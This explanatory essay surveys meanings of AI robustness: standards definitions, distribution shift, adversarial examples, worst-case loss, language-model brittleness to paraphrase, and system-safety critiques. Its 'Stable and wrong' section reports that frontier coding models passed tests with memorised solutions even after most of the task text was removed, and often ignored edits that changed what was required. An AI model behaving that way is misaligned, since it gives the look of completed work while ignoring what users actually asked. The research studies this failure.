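# Technical and Social Meanings of AI Robustness, and the Role of Explainability

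## The terms needed to discuss robustness and explainability

In artificial intelligence (AI), robustness is the ability of a model or system to keep doing what people require of it when circumstances change. Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable and true reasons for what the model or system does. Lawmakers, ethics committees and standards bodies ask for both, and policy writers often treat explainability as a means to robustness. These groups have not agreed on what has to stay stable in a robust system, how to measure it, or how much stability is enough.

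Researchers have not agreed on what robustness means. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of the term, notes that it is missing from the indexes of three influential machine-learning textbooks. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarises 380 papers and calls the notion "ill-defined". The general definition it takes from that literature concerns errors in a model's internal parameters, yet the two main branches of research it describes both concern changes to the model's inputs.

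Robustness has three meanings here. On the stable-performance conception, a model or system is robust if it keeps its measured performance when inputs or conditions change. On the in-use conception, robustness applies to the whole arrangement of software, people and organisation, which has to keep working safely. On the social well-being conception, a system that harms people or institutions is not robust even if it performs exactly as specified. For example, a program that ranks job applicants and stays equally accurate in every region of a country is robust in the first sense. It is not robust in the second sense if recruiters misread its scores, or in the third if it shuts capable people out of work.

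Freiesleben and Grote provide terms for comparing such demands. The robustness target is what must stay stable, the modifier is what may vary, and the tolerance is how much the target may change before the system stops counting as robust. Official requirements often leave at least one of these unspecified, which makes them impossible to test.

A few organisations write most of the guidelines and standards on AI robustness. The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed to draft ethics guidelines, listed "technical robustness and safety" among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), written by researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science and knowledge service, treats the two topics together for policymakers. The OECD, an intergovernmental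 organisation of mostly high-income countries, includes robustness in its AI principles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, writes guidelines and standards. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that publish jointly as ISO/IEC, have a series in progress on neural networks. One draft part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, draft the technical standards that are to specify the details of the EU AI Act, the law that makes robustness compulsory for "high-risk" systems.

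Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no one can observe robustness directly. Testers infer it from proxies, such as accuracy on a particular dataset, so the choice of proxy also determines what "robustness" means. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the agency's risk-management framework, leaves both the metrics and their thresholds to human judgment.

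### How developers train and test a model

Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers let a program extract patterns from examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, use the example of a spam filter. The developer collects emails, each with content X and a label Y, which is either "spam" or "not spam". We assume that the pairs (X, Y) are drawn at random from a probability distribution P, which represents the whole stream of mail. In training, the program searches for a function f that takes an email and returns a label. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair drawn from P.

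Nobody knows P, so the developer has to estimate accuracy from data. The emails that guided the search are a poor basis for the estimate because a flexible enough function can fit their chance features along with their real patterns, which is called overfitting. Grote and colleagues give the extreme case of a deep neural network trained on white noise, which will fit its training data very well and then fail on all new data.

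The usual remedy is to split the data into a training set, which the developer uses to search for f, and a test set, which is kept aside for estimating accuracy at the end. Many developers also set aside a validation set for choosing settings such as how fast the model learns. Each email added to the test set makes the accuracy estimate more precise but leaves one fewer for the search.

In return, the test score comes with a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, limits the chance that the score on n test examples misses the true accuracy by ε or more:

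$$\Pr\left(|\text{score} - \text{accuracy}| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 test emails, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. But the test emails are drawn from P, and the accuracy in the formula is accuracy on P. If next year's mail follows a different distribution, the inequality doesn't bound the filter's accuracy on that mail, and a test set ten times as large would not help. The guarantee also covers only the first test, because a developer who adjusts f after a disappointing score and tests again on the same emails has begun to train on the test set.

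This account is harder to apply to large language models, which developers train on much of the internet. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can still find data that such a model has not seen, or say where its training distribution ends.

### Models and systems

The model is the trained component, and the system is the model together with its software, interface and operating procedures. Hamon and colleagues describe a medical program that looks for tumours in images. The model computes the probability of a tumour, and the program answers yes if that probability is above a threshold that somebody chose. Lowering the threshold leaves the model unchanged, but the system then misses fewer tumours and raises more false alarms.

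People use a model's output after the threshold has been applied. A clinician who reads the output also has other evidence and usually a preliminary opinion, so Grote and colleagues separate the model's predictions, which a test set measures, from the decisions that people base on them.

The first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, is hard to attribute to a model alone. Hamon and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, report that the software classified the pedestrian alternately as a vehicle and an unknown object, then as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact. It recognized that the bicycle was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, and the human operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Misclassification contributed to the collision, but so did a design that made no provision for jaywalkers and a handover that left the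 operator no time to act.

### Distribution shift and adversarial examples

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms would have learned to rely on dry cough and loss of smell. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times and, as Freiesleben and Grote note, those symptoms had become less common among the infected. The model would then miss cases, even though nobody had altered it and its original test score was correct. According to Hornischer (2026), AI researchers who go beyond an intuitive notion of robustness usually take it to mean immunity to some shift of this kind.

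An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Hamon and colleagues show a photograph of a school bus that a standard image classifier labels correctly. When they make small changes to the pixels, almost imperceptible to a person, the classifier assigns a wrong label with high confidence. An attacker does not need the model's internal details, because a limited series of well-chosen queries can be enough to build a working approximation of it, and inputs that fool one model often fool another.

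Freiesleben and Grote also count adversarial attacks as distribution shifts, caused by an opponent rather than the environment. This classification is reasonable, but the two kinds of shift need different tests. A random sample of foggy photographs gives a fair estimate of how well a model performs in fog, but not of how well it performs against an opponent who keeps trying inputs until one makes the model fail.

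### Robustness and its neighbours

Official documents use several other terms that are close in meaning to robustness. The definitions below mostly follow NIST, which took many of them from ISO/IEC. Generalisation is defined in the narrower sense common in machine learning.

| Term | What it asks | How it differs from robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the results close to the true values? | A model can be accurate on one test set and poor under other conditions. |
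| Reliability | Does the system perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions? | Reliability holds the conditions fixed; robustness lets them vary. |
| Generalisation | Does the model do well on examples it has not seen? | The new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. |
| Resilience | Can the system return to normal after an unexpected adverse event? | A resilient system may fail and recover; a robust one keeps performing. |
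| Security | Can the system resist attacks and unauthorised access, and recover from them? | Security concerns opponents; robustness also covers fog, new cameras and new patients. |
| Safety | Does the system avoid endangering life, health, property or the environment? | A system can perform stably and still be dangerous, if what it stably does is harmful. |

Other authors draw these distinctions differently, and NIST does not keep to all of them. It writes "robustness or generalizability" as if they were the same property, whereas Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness requires generalisation and also covers performance in real deployment. NIST also includes part of safety in robustness, because it says a robust system should minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Its definition of resilience includes withstanding adverse events as well as recovering from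 them, which makes resilience very similar to robustness.

Writers also disagree about which term contains which. The EU expert group lists resilience, accuracy and reliability under the heading of robustness and safety. Hamon and colleagues use reliability as the heading for both poor performance in normal conditions and hidden vulnerabilities. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, treats reliability and robustness as separate, since a model can be reliable without being interpretable or robust to distribution shift. He thinks interpretability and robustness matter instead because a model gives its users knowledge only if it would also have been right in other circumstances and bases its decisions on the right features. The wrong features include spurious ones, which predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection with it.

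These differences can mislead buyers. A supplier who shows that a product is reliable in NIST's sense has shown that it works under stated conditions, but a buyer who uses the word as Hamon and colleagues do will think that someone has also looked for vulnerabilities. Security and safety are also easily confused. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions, and reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for the two kinds of incident. The terms for attacks are still changing too. In November 2026, NIST released a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning for public comment (NIST, 2026). The draft refers to "super intelligence" systems, using the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

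### Kinds of explanation

A large neural network is opaque in that its developers can read every one of its parameters and still be unable to tell from them why it marked a particular email as spam. Explanations are attempts to make such decisions understandable, and they vary in scope, source and form.

A global explanation covers a whole model. It describes which features the model uses and how it combines them, what data the model suits (for example, only data on men aged 50 to 80), and how its output becomes a decision. A local explanation covers a single decision. A bank's auditor probably needs a global explanation, while a customer the bank turned down has more use for a local one.

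Interpretable models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for a person to follow without a separate explanation. They are not used everywhere because researchers dispute whether simple models can always match the accuracy of complex ones. For other models, researchers produce post-hoc explanations, which are made after the fact and from outside the model. One common method is to record an opaque model's answers to many chosen inputs, then train a simple surrogate model that imitates those answers and that people can read. The surrogate may not produce its answers in the same way as the original, so the literature uses the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Hamon and colleagues warn that most explanation methods are themselves statistical tools, subject to uncertainty and error.

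Two forms of explanation are common. Feature importance ranks or highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. For a photograph that a classifier has labelled "squirrel", it may appear as a bright patch over the animal's head. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the outcome, for example that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. In an example from Hamon and colleagues, a university's scoring system rejects a scholarship applicant with an average of 12.6, and she learns that an average above 14 would have won the scholarship. She now knows what to aim for, but not how the system weighs mathematics against physics, or whether it should.

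The usage of "explainability" and "interpretability" is also unsettled. NIST uses explainability to mean how a system reached a decision, and interpretability to mean why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. Tocchetti and colleagues use explainability for the whole field, including both simple models and post-hoc methods. Many writers treat the two words as synonyms.

In their survey, Tocchetti and colleagues identify three lines of research that connect explainability and robustness. Some researchers use explanations to make models more robust. Others test whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly. A third group studies how making a model more robust affects its explainability, and in particular whether the model then relies on the features a person would expect.

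## Robustness as stable performance

If robustness means stable performance, nearly every model or none could count as robust, depending on which changes in inputs or conditions we consider and how large they may be.

### Freiesleben and Grote's definition

In everyday speech a single thing is robust, such as a person who rarely falls ill or a coffee machine that rarely breaks. Freiesleben and Grote argue that the word always needs a modifier as well as a target, and also a domain, which is the range of changes to the modifier that count. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

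$$\text{for all } m \in D: \quad d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)\big) \le \alpha$$

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, and α the tolerance; d measures the distance between two values of the target.

The expression do(M = m), from the study of causation, means that someone sets M to the value m, which is different from observing cases where M happens to be m. Suppose an eye clinic's model does worse on photographs from the older of its two cameras. If the older camera is in the ward with the sickest patients, the clinic can't tell from its records whether the camera or the patients cause the difference. Photographing the same patients with both cameras would settle the question. The model is robust to a change of camera if its performance would hold in such an experiment, even if nobody runs it.

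The words "for all" make the definition strict. If even one camera in the domain ruins the model's performance, the model is not robust, however rare that camera is. Freiesleben and Grote use this to separate robustness from uncertainty quantification, in which researchers weight each scenario by its probability and can therefore get a reassuring result even if the model fails badly in an unlikely scenario. Under the strict definition, whether a model counts as robust depends heavily on who defines the domain, since no model passes if the domain is wide enough and every model passes if it contains only changes that have no effect on the target.

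The size of an acceptable drop in performance depends on the model's use. Freiesleben and Grote would tolerate a much smaller drop in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

### Noise, shift and attack

The table below applies the scheme to their running example, a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. In each row, the target is the share of X-rays the model classifies correctly. The domains and tolerances are invented for illustration.

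| Kind of change | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random grain in the image | Grain up to the level of the worst scanner in use | 1 percentage point |
| Distribution shift | The mix of scanners and patients | The five hospitals that plan to use the model | 3 points at any one hospital |
| Adversarial change | Pixel values, which an opponent chooses | Any change of up to 2% of the brightness scale in each pixel | 5 points |

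A model can succeed on one row of the table and fail on the others. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinic staff had taken them in poor light. Another model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using hooks at the edges of the images, a spurious feature that would not help in another hospital. In an adversarial case, a coloured patch in the scene disabled a system that self-driving cars use to track motion.

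The remedies differ too. Against noise and many natural shifts, developers can add copies of the training images with, for example, a different contrast or background, so that the model stops relying on those details. Defences against attackers have worked less well. Freiesleben and Grote report that the common ones tend to work only against certain attacks and may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. They trace this to training, which rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see but an attacker can alter. Removing these patterns makes attacks harder, but it also removes some of the information the model uses to answer correctly.

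A model can also cause a shift itself, when people change their behaviour in response to its predictions.

### Why generalisation is not enough

Freiesleben and Grote regard generalisation as a guarantee for a static environment, whereas questions of robustness arise when the environment changes. Robustness also differs from extrapolation, which is prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data. Extrapolation relies on the relation between inputs and correct answers staying the same, but some shifts change that relation too.

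Some researchers use the phrase "out-of-distribution generalisation" for what is left over. Freiesleben and Grote prefer "robustness", mainly because people who use the longer phrase rarely state which distributions they mean, how large a drop in performance they would accept, or whether the model must also do well on ordinary test data. A careful author could fix this by supplying these details. Their other reason is harder to answer. Out-of-distribution generalisation concerns only performance, but one can also ask whether a single prediction or an explanation is stable. For instance, an auditor can make an applicant's gender the modifier and check that the prediction doesn't change.

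Freiesleben and Grote also call ordinary generalisation a necessary condition for robustness, but their definition doesn't guarantee it. A model that answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a fair coin is right half the time on every distribution, so its expected accuracy never changes and it satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero. They would answer that robustness is relative to how well the model did at the start, and that for a model this bad "robustness is the least of its problems". That is a fair reply, but it makes good initial performance a separate condition that someone has to check.

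### Loss under shift and in the worst case

To put numbers on stability, researchers usually start from a loss function ℓ, which assigns a penalty to each output. The simplest version is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss of a model f on its training distribution P is then

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

With the 0-or-1 penalty this is just the error rate, that is, the share of cases from P that the model gets wrong. If the model then meets a different distribution Q, the loss gap is

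$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$$

or how much more often the model errs in the new conditions than in the old ones.

The draft standard on statistical methods from ISO (2025) gives the example of a German speech recogniser whose intended users are half men and half women. Suppose (these figures are invented) that it gets 6% of men's words wrong and 16% of women's, for an average error of 11%. At a company where 80% of the speakers are women, the error rises to 14%, a gap of 3 points. Where 80% are men, it falls to 8%, a gap of minus 3. Read strictly, Freiesleben and Grote's formula treats both companies alike because a distance has no sign. With a tolerance of 2 points, the recogniser therefore fails at both, even though its error at the second is lower than average. Most buyers would care only about the rise in error at the first company. The ISO draft tests for a drop in performance, which is more sensible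 when the target is accuracy.

Often nobody knows Q in advance. A cautious developer can then name a whole set U of plausible distributions and look for the worst of them:

$$\sup_{Q \in U} R_Q(f)$$

If U contains every possible mix of men and women, the worst-case error is 16%, which occurs when all the speakers are women. Adding mixes that include children or Austrians could only raise this figure or leave it unchanged.

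An attacker has finer control than this, and can adapt the change to each input. If each input may move by at most ε, the worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\Big]$$

This is the model's average loss over cases drawn from P, when each case is altered by the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest.

The gap measures a difference in performance, while both worst-case formulas measure the level of performance. The coin-tossing model has a gap of zero but a worst-case error of at least 50%, so a tester who reports only the gap will miss how poorly the model performs.

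### A small example

We can work out the worst case by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier multiplies the first coordinate of an input by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The input (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer is yes.

If an opponent can move each coordinate by up to ε, the most damaging move lowers the first coordinate by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε, and raises the second by ε, which reduces it by another ε. The score can therefore fall by at most 3ε. The decision is safe for any ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the opponent can reach the input (0.5, 1), which scores zero.

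That limit depends on how we measure the change. If the opponent may move the input by a total straight-line distance of ε, instead of by ε in each coordinate, the largest possible fall is √5 × ε, or about 2.24ε, and the decision is safe up to an ε of about 0.67. The classifier and the input are the same in both cases, so a report that a decision is "robust up to 0.6" is incomplete unless it says how distance was measured.

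Random noise is much less harmful than changes chosen by an opponent. If ε is 0.6 and each coordinate moves up or down by that amount at random, only one of the four equally likely outcomes changes the answer to no. A tester who tried random changes would find the decision correct three times out of four, while an opponent would overturn it every time.

The difference grows with the number of coordinates. A linear classifier might take images of 10,000 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1, and give each pixel a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An opponent who moves every pixel by ε can lower the score by 100ε. An ε of 0.015 therefore reduces a score of 1.5 to zero. That is about four steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel out.

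Neural networks have no such simple formula, and finding the exact worst case for a large network is usually impractical. Testers can search for damaging inputs, but a search that finds none proves little, because a better search might find one. The ISO draft likewise notes that statistical methods in general can find counterexamples but, unlike some formal proofs, cannot guarantee that none exist.

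### "Under any circumstances"

ISO/IEC's 2021 overview of neural-network robustness defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". A note adds that these circumstances may include hardware failure as well as changes in the input. arc42, a website on software quality, quotes almost the same definition from ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems. That standard uses "functional correctness" instead of "performance", which software engineers use to mean speed and efficiency.

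No system satisfies this definition literally. No system can perform without electricity. Even if we set hardware aside, any classifier that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on the set of inputs it gets wrong. A classifier that made no mistakes today would make them once the correct answers changed, as they did when COVID-19 mutated. Freiesleben and Grote cite the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory for the general point that every model's performance drops on some distributions.

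The standards bodies evidently don't mean "under any circumstances" literally either. The first step in the 2021 workflow is to state robustness goals, including the degree to which the system has to be robust, which would be unnecessary if every system had to be robust under any circumstances. The 2025 ISO draft repeats the phrase, but calls it a general goal with several related properties behind it and adds requirements missing from the definition. The organisation must define and document the intended domain and the unusual conditions it has in mind, and set a threshold before the assessment. The system counts as robust "along that property" if its drop in performance is below the threshold.

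The draft separates unusual conditions inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany, a cheap microphone, background talk and technical words borrowed from English are all inside the domain. Austrian German is outside it, and a supplier may test it just to let users know what to expect. The draft counts adversarial examples as inside the domain, whereas Freiesleben and Grote view an attack as a kind of distribution shift. The difference could matter in a dispute, because under the draft's classification a supplier who promised robustness only within the intended domain could not dismiss an attack as a condition the product was never meant for.

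If the organisation sets no threshold at the start of a project, it may set one later, during design and development, in light of a baseline evaluation of the model's performance. This provision is weaker than it looks, because a developer who already knows roughly how the model behaves can choose a threshold that it will pass.

### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

All of these tests compare accuracy before and after a change. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) object that accuracy was designed to assess performance, and that nobody has given a theoretical reason why it should also measure robustness. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual predictions change. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 X-rays. Technicians repeat the scans on a new machine, and the model again gets 10 wrong, but a different 10. Accuracy is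 90% both times and the loss gap is zero, yet 20 patients have received a different answer because the machine changed.

Carvalho and colleagues propose a measure called posterior agreement, based on how closely a model's probabilities for the possible answers match on the original and shifted data. They tested it on adversarial attacks and on models applied to new domains, and report that it distinguished between models better than accuracy did. It also does not require the correct answers for the shifted data, which is useful when, for example, a hospital has images from a new scanner but no confirmed diagnoses yet.

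The measure suits covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. It wouldn't have helped with the mutated virus. A fixed model gives the same symptoms the same answer in 2022 as in 2020, so its answers agree perfectly even though more of them are wrong. Agreement also does not show that the answers were right to begin with. If a tumour detector answers "no tumour" to every scan, its answers agree under any change. If 1% of patients have tumours, it is also 99% accurate, even though it misses every tumour. Agreement is therefore useful alongside accuracy but cannot replace it.

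### Hornischer's limits

In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer argues that for most interesting tasks, no model can be robust in every decision it makes, on the usual definition of robustness.

His simplest version concerns a model that reads handwritten digits. The model robustly classifies a picture as a 2 if it gives the same answer for every picture within some fixed distance ε of it. Suppose we trust the model's 2s only if they are all robust in this sense, and suppose we can turn any realistic picture into any other by gradual changes that pass only through realistic pictures. Take a picture that the model calls a 2 and one that it calls a 7, and divide the path between them into steps shorter than ε. The first picture is robustly a 2, so the model must also call the second a 2. The second must be robust too, so the third is a 2, and so on until the model has to call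 the last picture a 2, which contradicts its answer of 7. A model can therefore meet the requirement only if it calls every realistic picture a 2 or calls none of them a 2.

The linear classifier from earlier answers "yes" to inputs that score between 0 and 3ε, but a small change to the input can change that answer. With ε at 0.1, this applies to every input with a positive score of 0.3 or less. Different weights would move this strip of inputs or change its width, but every linear classifier that gives both answers has one.

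One might reject the assumption about gradual changes, since it isn't obvious that every picture halfway between a 2 and a 7 is realistic. Hornischer's main theorem does without it. He leaves "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined and assumes four principles about them:

- Factivity: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
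- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent. If we trust the model's 7s, there should be some picture, perhaps a clearly written 2 or a black square, that it robustly does not call a 7.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the claim that a small change cannot trick the model into it. In other words, on each input the model either shows the behaviour or robustly does not show it.

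Together, the four principles rule out any boundary between inputs where a trustworthy behaviour is present and similar inputs where it is absent. The proof adapts the logician Frederic Fitch's argument about unknowable truths. Suppose that on some input a small change could trick the model into answering "7". Then the claim that nobody can trick it is false on that input. By Moore-closure, that claim describes a trustworthy behaviour, so by Countermodels there must be an input on which it is robustly false. On that second input, the model robustly does not answer "7", but a small change makes it answer "7". This is a contradiction, so there are no trickable inputs.

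Hornischer considers three ways of making robustness precise. The first uses one fixed ε for all inputs, so the four principles hold and the unwelcome conclusion follows. That conclusion is harmless if the classes lie in well-separated clusters, but in many tasks they do not. The second lets ε shrink as an input approaches the boundary. The Countermodels principle then fails and the conclusion no longer follows, but this notion of robustness is too weak. Typical neural networks are continuous functions, so nearly any classifier built on one would count as robust regardless of its training. Under the third, probabilistic option, a decision is robust if the model would make it on most similar inputs, for example with a probability above 0.7. Hornischer finds this option promising but unfinished.

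The fixed-ε result concerns a requirement that every input must meet. Freiesleben and Grote's scheme allows a tolerance, so if the target is overall accuracy, a model can pass even when 1% of its inputs lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out most practical robustness targets, but it is a reason to doubt a contract or standard that promises a fixed safety margin around every decision, unless someone has shown that the classes are far enough apart.

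### How robust current language models are

Much of the early evidence on robustness came from image classifiers, which researchers had shown by 2013 to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. For language models, the natural thing to vary is the wording of the question. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, and several groups have tested whether this holds.

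*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 language models on reworded versions of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, changes in vocabulary lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. On SQuAD, a reading test, the same changes lowered F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 3.38 and 2.72 points. On AMEGA, which tests adherence to medical guidelines, they lowered scores by 1.25 and 0.54 points. The effect of vocabulary on MMLU was highly statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models.

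An earlier paper, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions. On MMLU, 28 of them did worse on the paraphrases, five stayed within the normal spread and one improved. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The benchmark results are therefore not very robust to paraphrase as a measure of a model's score, but they are mostly robust for judging which of two models is better.

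These falls may occur because the models are sensitive to wording, or because they saw the original questions in training. In the second case, the original scores were too high and the reworded test is more accurate. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* reports that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and the fall. This would fit the second explanation if larger models memorise more. But larger models also tend to start from higher scores, so they have more accuracy to lose than models scoring near chance. The relation with size also varied by task, so these results are not enough to conclude that scale makes models brittle.

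Better models have not clearly solved the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests changes to individual words, padding, added material and paraphrase. It measures how far performance falls from the unaltered prompt to the worst version in each group, which amounts to a worst-case loss over a small domain. Commercial frontier models scored higher on average than open-weight models but were "similarly susceptible" to the changes. The paper also suggests that when a language model writes the paraphrases, it may standardise the language and make the questions easier, so paraphrase tests could understate the problem. These figures may not carry over to stronger models released since.

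These benchmarks score single answers. Small failures have more chances to matter in an agent, a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. If an odd phrase derails one step in a hundred, and the steps fail independently, an agent completes a fifty-step task without a mishap only about 60% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since real agents may notice and repair some of their errors. The ISO draft includes a relevant property called reachability, which is whether an agent's sequence of actions can lead to a given set of states. It warns that a test on sampled sequences can miss the ones that reach those states, and it recommends statistical methods only when the range of outputs is small enough. A general-purpose language agent's range of outputs is far too large to meet that condition.

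### Stable and wrong

Stable performance is sometimes a fault. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) examined 11,853 responses to edited programming tasks from six frontier models of the time. When the researchers deleted 90% of a task's text, about 85% of the programs still passed the original tests. The researchers read this as evidence that the models were falling back on memorised solutions. Masking a single descriptive function name lowered pass rates by up to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the models were inferring the task from the name. When a small edit changed which program was correct, by reversing a condition or changing a unit, fewer than half of the models adapted.

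A tester who counted only unchanged outputs would have given those models credit for ignoring the instructions. The ISO draft deals with this by having testers specify the expected response where the method needs it. For example, typos shouldn't change the output of a program that judges the mood of a text, but adding a cheerful sentence shouldn't lower its confidence that the mood is positive by more than a set margin.

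The main objection to the stable-performance conception is that a system can be consistently wrong or harmful and still be robust. Testers can address the first problem by reporting worst-case loss, which includes ordinary errors, instead of the gap alone. Harm is harder to address because every formula in this section measures loss against a label, and the label itself may be faulty. Suppose a company trains a model to predict whom its recruiters would have hired, and those recruiters used to turn down qualified women. A model with a very low worst-case loss will faithfully reproduce their decisions in every branch office, even under attack.

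Defenders of the narrow view reply that other requirements cover this. The ISO draft treats functional correctness as a separate property on which robustness builds, and guidelines have their own headings for safety and fairness. Keeping these requirements separate also helps engineers diagnose failures. If a hiring model fails a narrow robustness test, they know that its performance changed and can look for the cause. They would learn much less from a failure on a test that also covered fairness and public benefit.

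The reply is convincing for accuracy, because testers have to measure accuracy anyway to see whether it drops. For harm, the reply holds only if somebody has set the other requirement and checks it, and a company that has passed a robustness test may feel little pressure to look further. Freiesleben and Grote acknowledge that in medicine and criminal justice, analyzing the model's performance may not be enough, because the outcome also depends on how the model and the decision-makers interact.

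## Robustness of an AI system in use by people and organisations

On the in-use conception, robustness is a property of the whole arrangement of software, its operators, the people it affects and the institution that runs it. The target is an outcome, such as patients getting treatment in time, and the modifiers include many changes that don't alter the model's inputs. For example, staff may get busier or use the software for a job it wasn't designed for, operators may stop checking it after months of right answers, or a manager may start to reward speed.

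Suppose a hospital program flags patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors check the patients it doesn't flag. (The figures here are invented.) The program is equally accurate on quiet and busy nights, missing 10 of every 100 patients with sepsis. On a quiet night the doctors find 8 of those 10, so 2 go untreated. On a busy night they find only 3, so 7 go untreated.

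The hospital then buys a better program, which misses 5 in 100. The doctors come to trust it and look less carefully, so they find 1 of the 5 even on quiet nights. As a result, 4 patients go untreated instead of 2, although the new program misses half as many. This is over-reliance, in which people give a system's output more weight than it deserves.

A developer could try to cover such problems by adding social disturbances to the model's tests, such as notes that a hurried nurse left half finished. These tests are useful, but they still measure only stable performance, over a wider domain. They would miss the 7 untreated patients, whose treatment depends on what the doctors do after the program gives its answer. To find those patients, a tester has to include the doctors, either by watching real night shifts or by simulating them. The accuracy of a simulation depends on its assumptions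 about how tired doctors behave.

### The system-safety argument

The case for judging the whole arrangement comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that developed in the twentieth century as technology grew more complex. Its practitioners look for hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm, and try to remove or control them. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the discipline in a response to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply it by way of past disasters. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.) Their argument has four steps:

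1. Whether people come to harm depends on how all the parts of an arrangement behave together in their surroundings, so safety is a property of the whole.
2. Engineers specify each part on the basis of assumptions about the other parts and the surroundings.
3. When one of those assumptions is false, parts that all meet their specifications can still cause harm together.
4. A test showing that a part meets its specification, even under a wide range of disturbances, therefore doesn't show that the arrangement is safe.

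Kroll and colleagues illustrate this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a subsystem to the aircraft and told regulators that its success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and two fatal crashes followed. A faulty sensor triggered the subsystem in both crashes, so this isn't a pure case of the third step, but it shows that a good record in one arrangement proves little about another.

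An engineer might object that if harm followed, one of the specifications must have been wrong and should be rewritten. This is often true, and it is consistent with most of the argument, because nobody can write the better specification by studying the component alone. Dobbe advises setting safety goals for the whole arrangement in its context of use, then deriving from them what each component must do.

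Dobbe also argues that a safe arrangement can contain unreliable parts. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation is safe because crews update forecasts with live measurements and train for sudden changes. His example of a reliable system that is unsafe is accurate facial recognition that helps someone persecute a minority. This example is less useful here because the operator intends the harm. Whether such harm counts against robustness is a question for the social well-being conception.

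He objects that the International AI Safety Report defines a system too narrowly. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. But the report also describes a system-safety approach that covers human factors and organisational structures, so the dispute is largely about emphasis.

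Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because safety claims need a context of use and a general-purpose model has no particular one. By this reasoning, nobody can certify such a model as safe on its own. Particular uses may still be safe, and a hospital could assess the one it has in mind. For safety-critical work, Dobbe would often prefer a simpler model, which engineers can analyse more easily.

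### A screening model in Thai clinics

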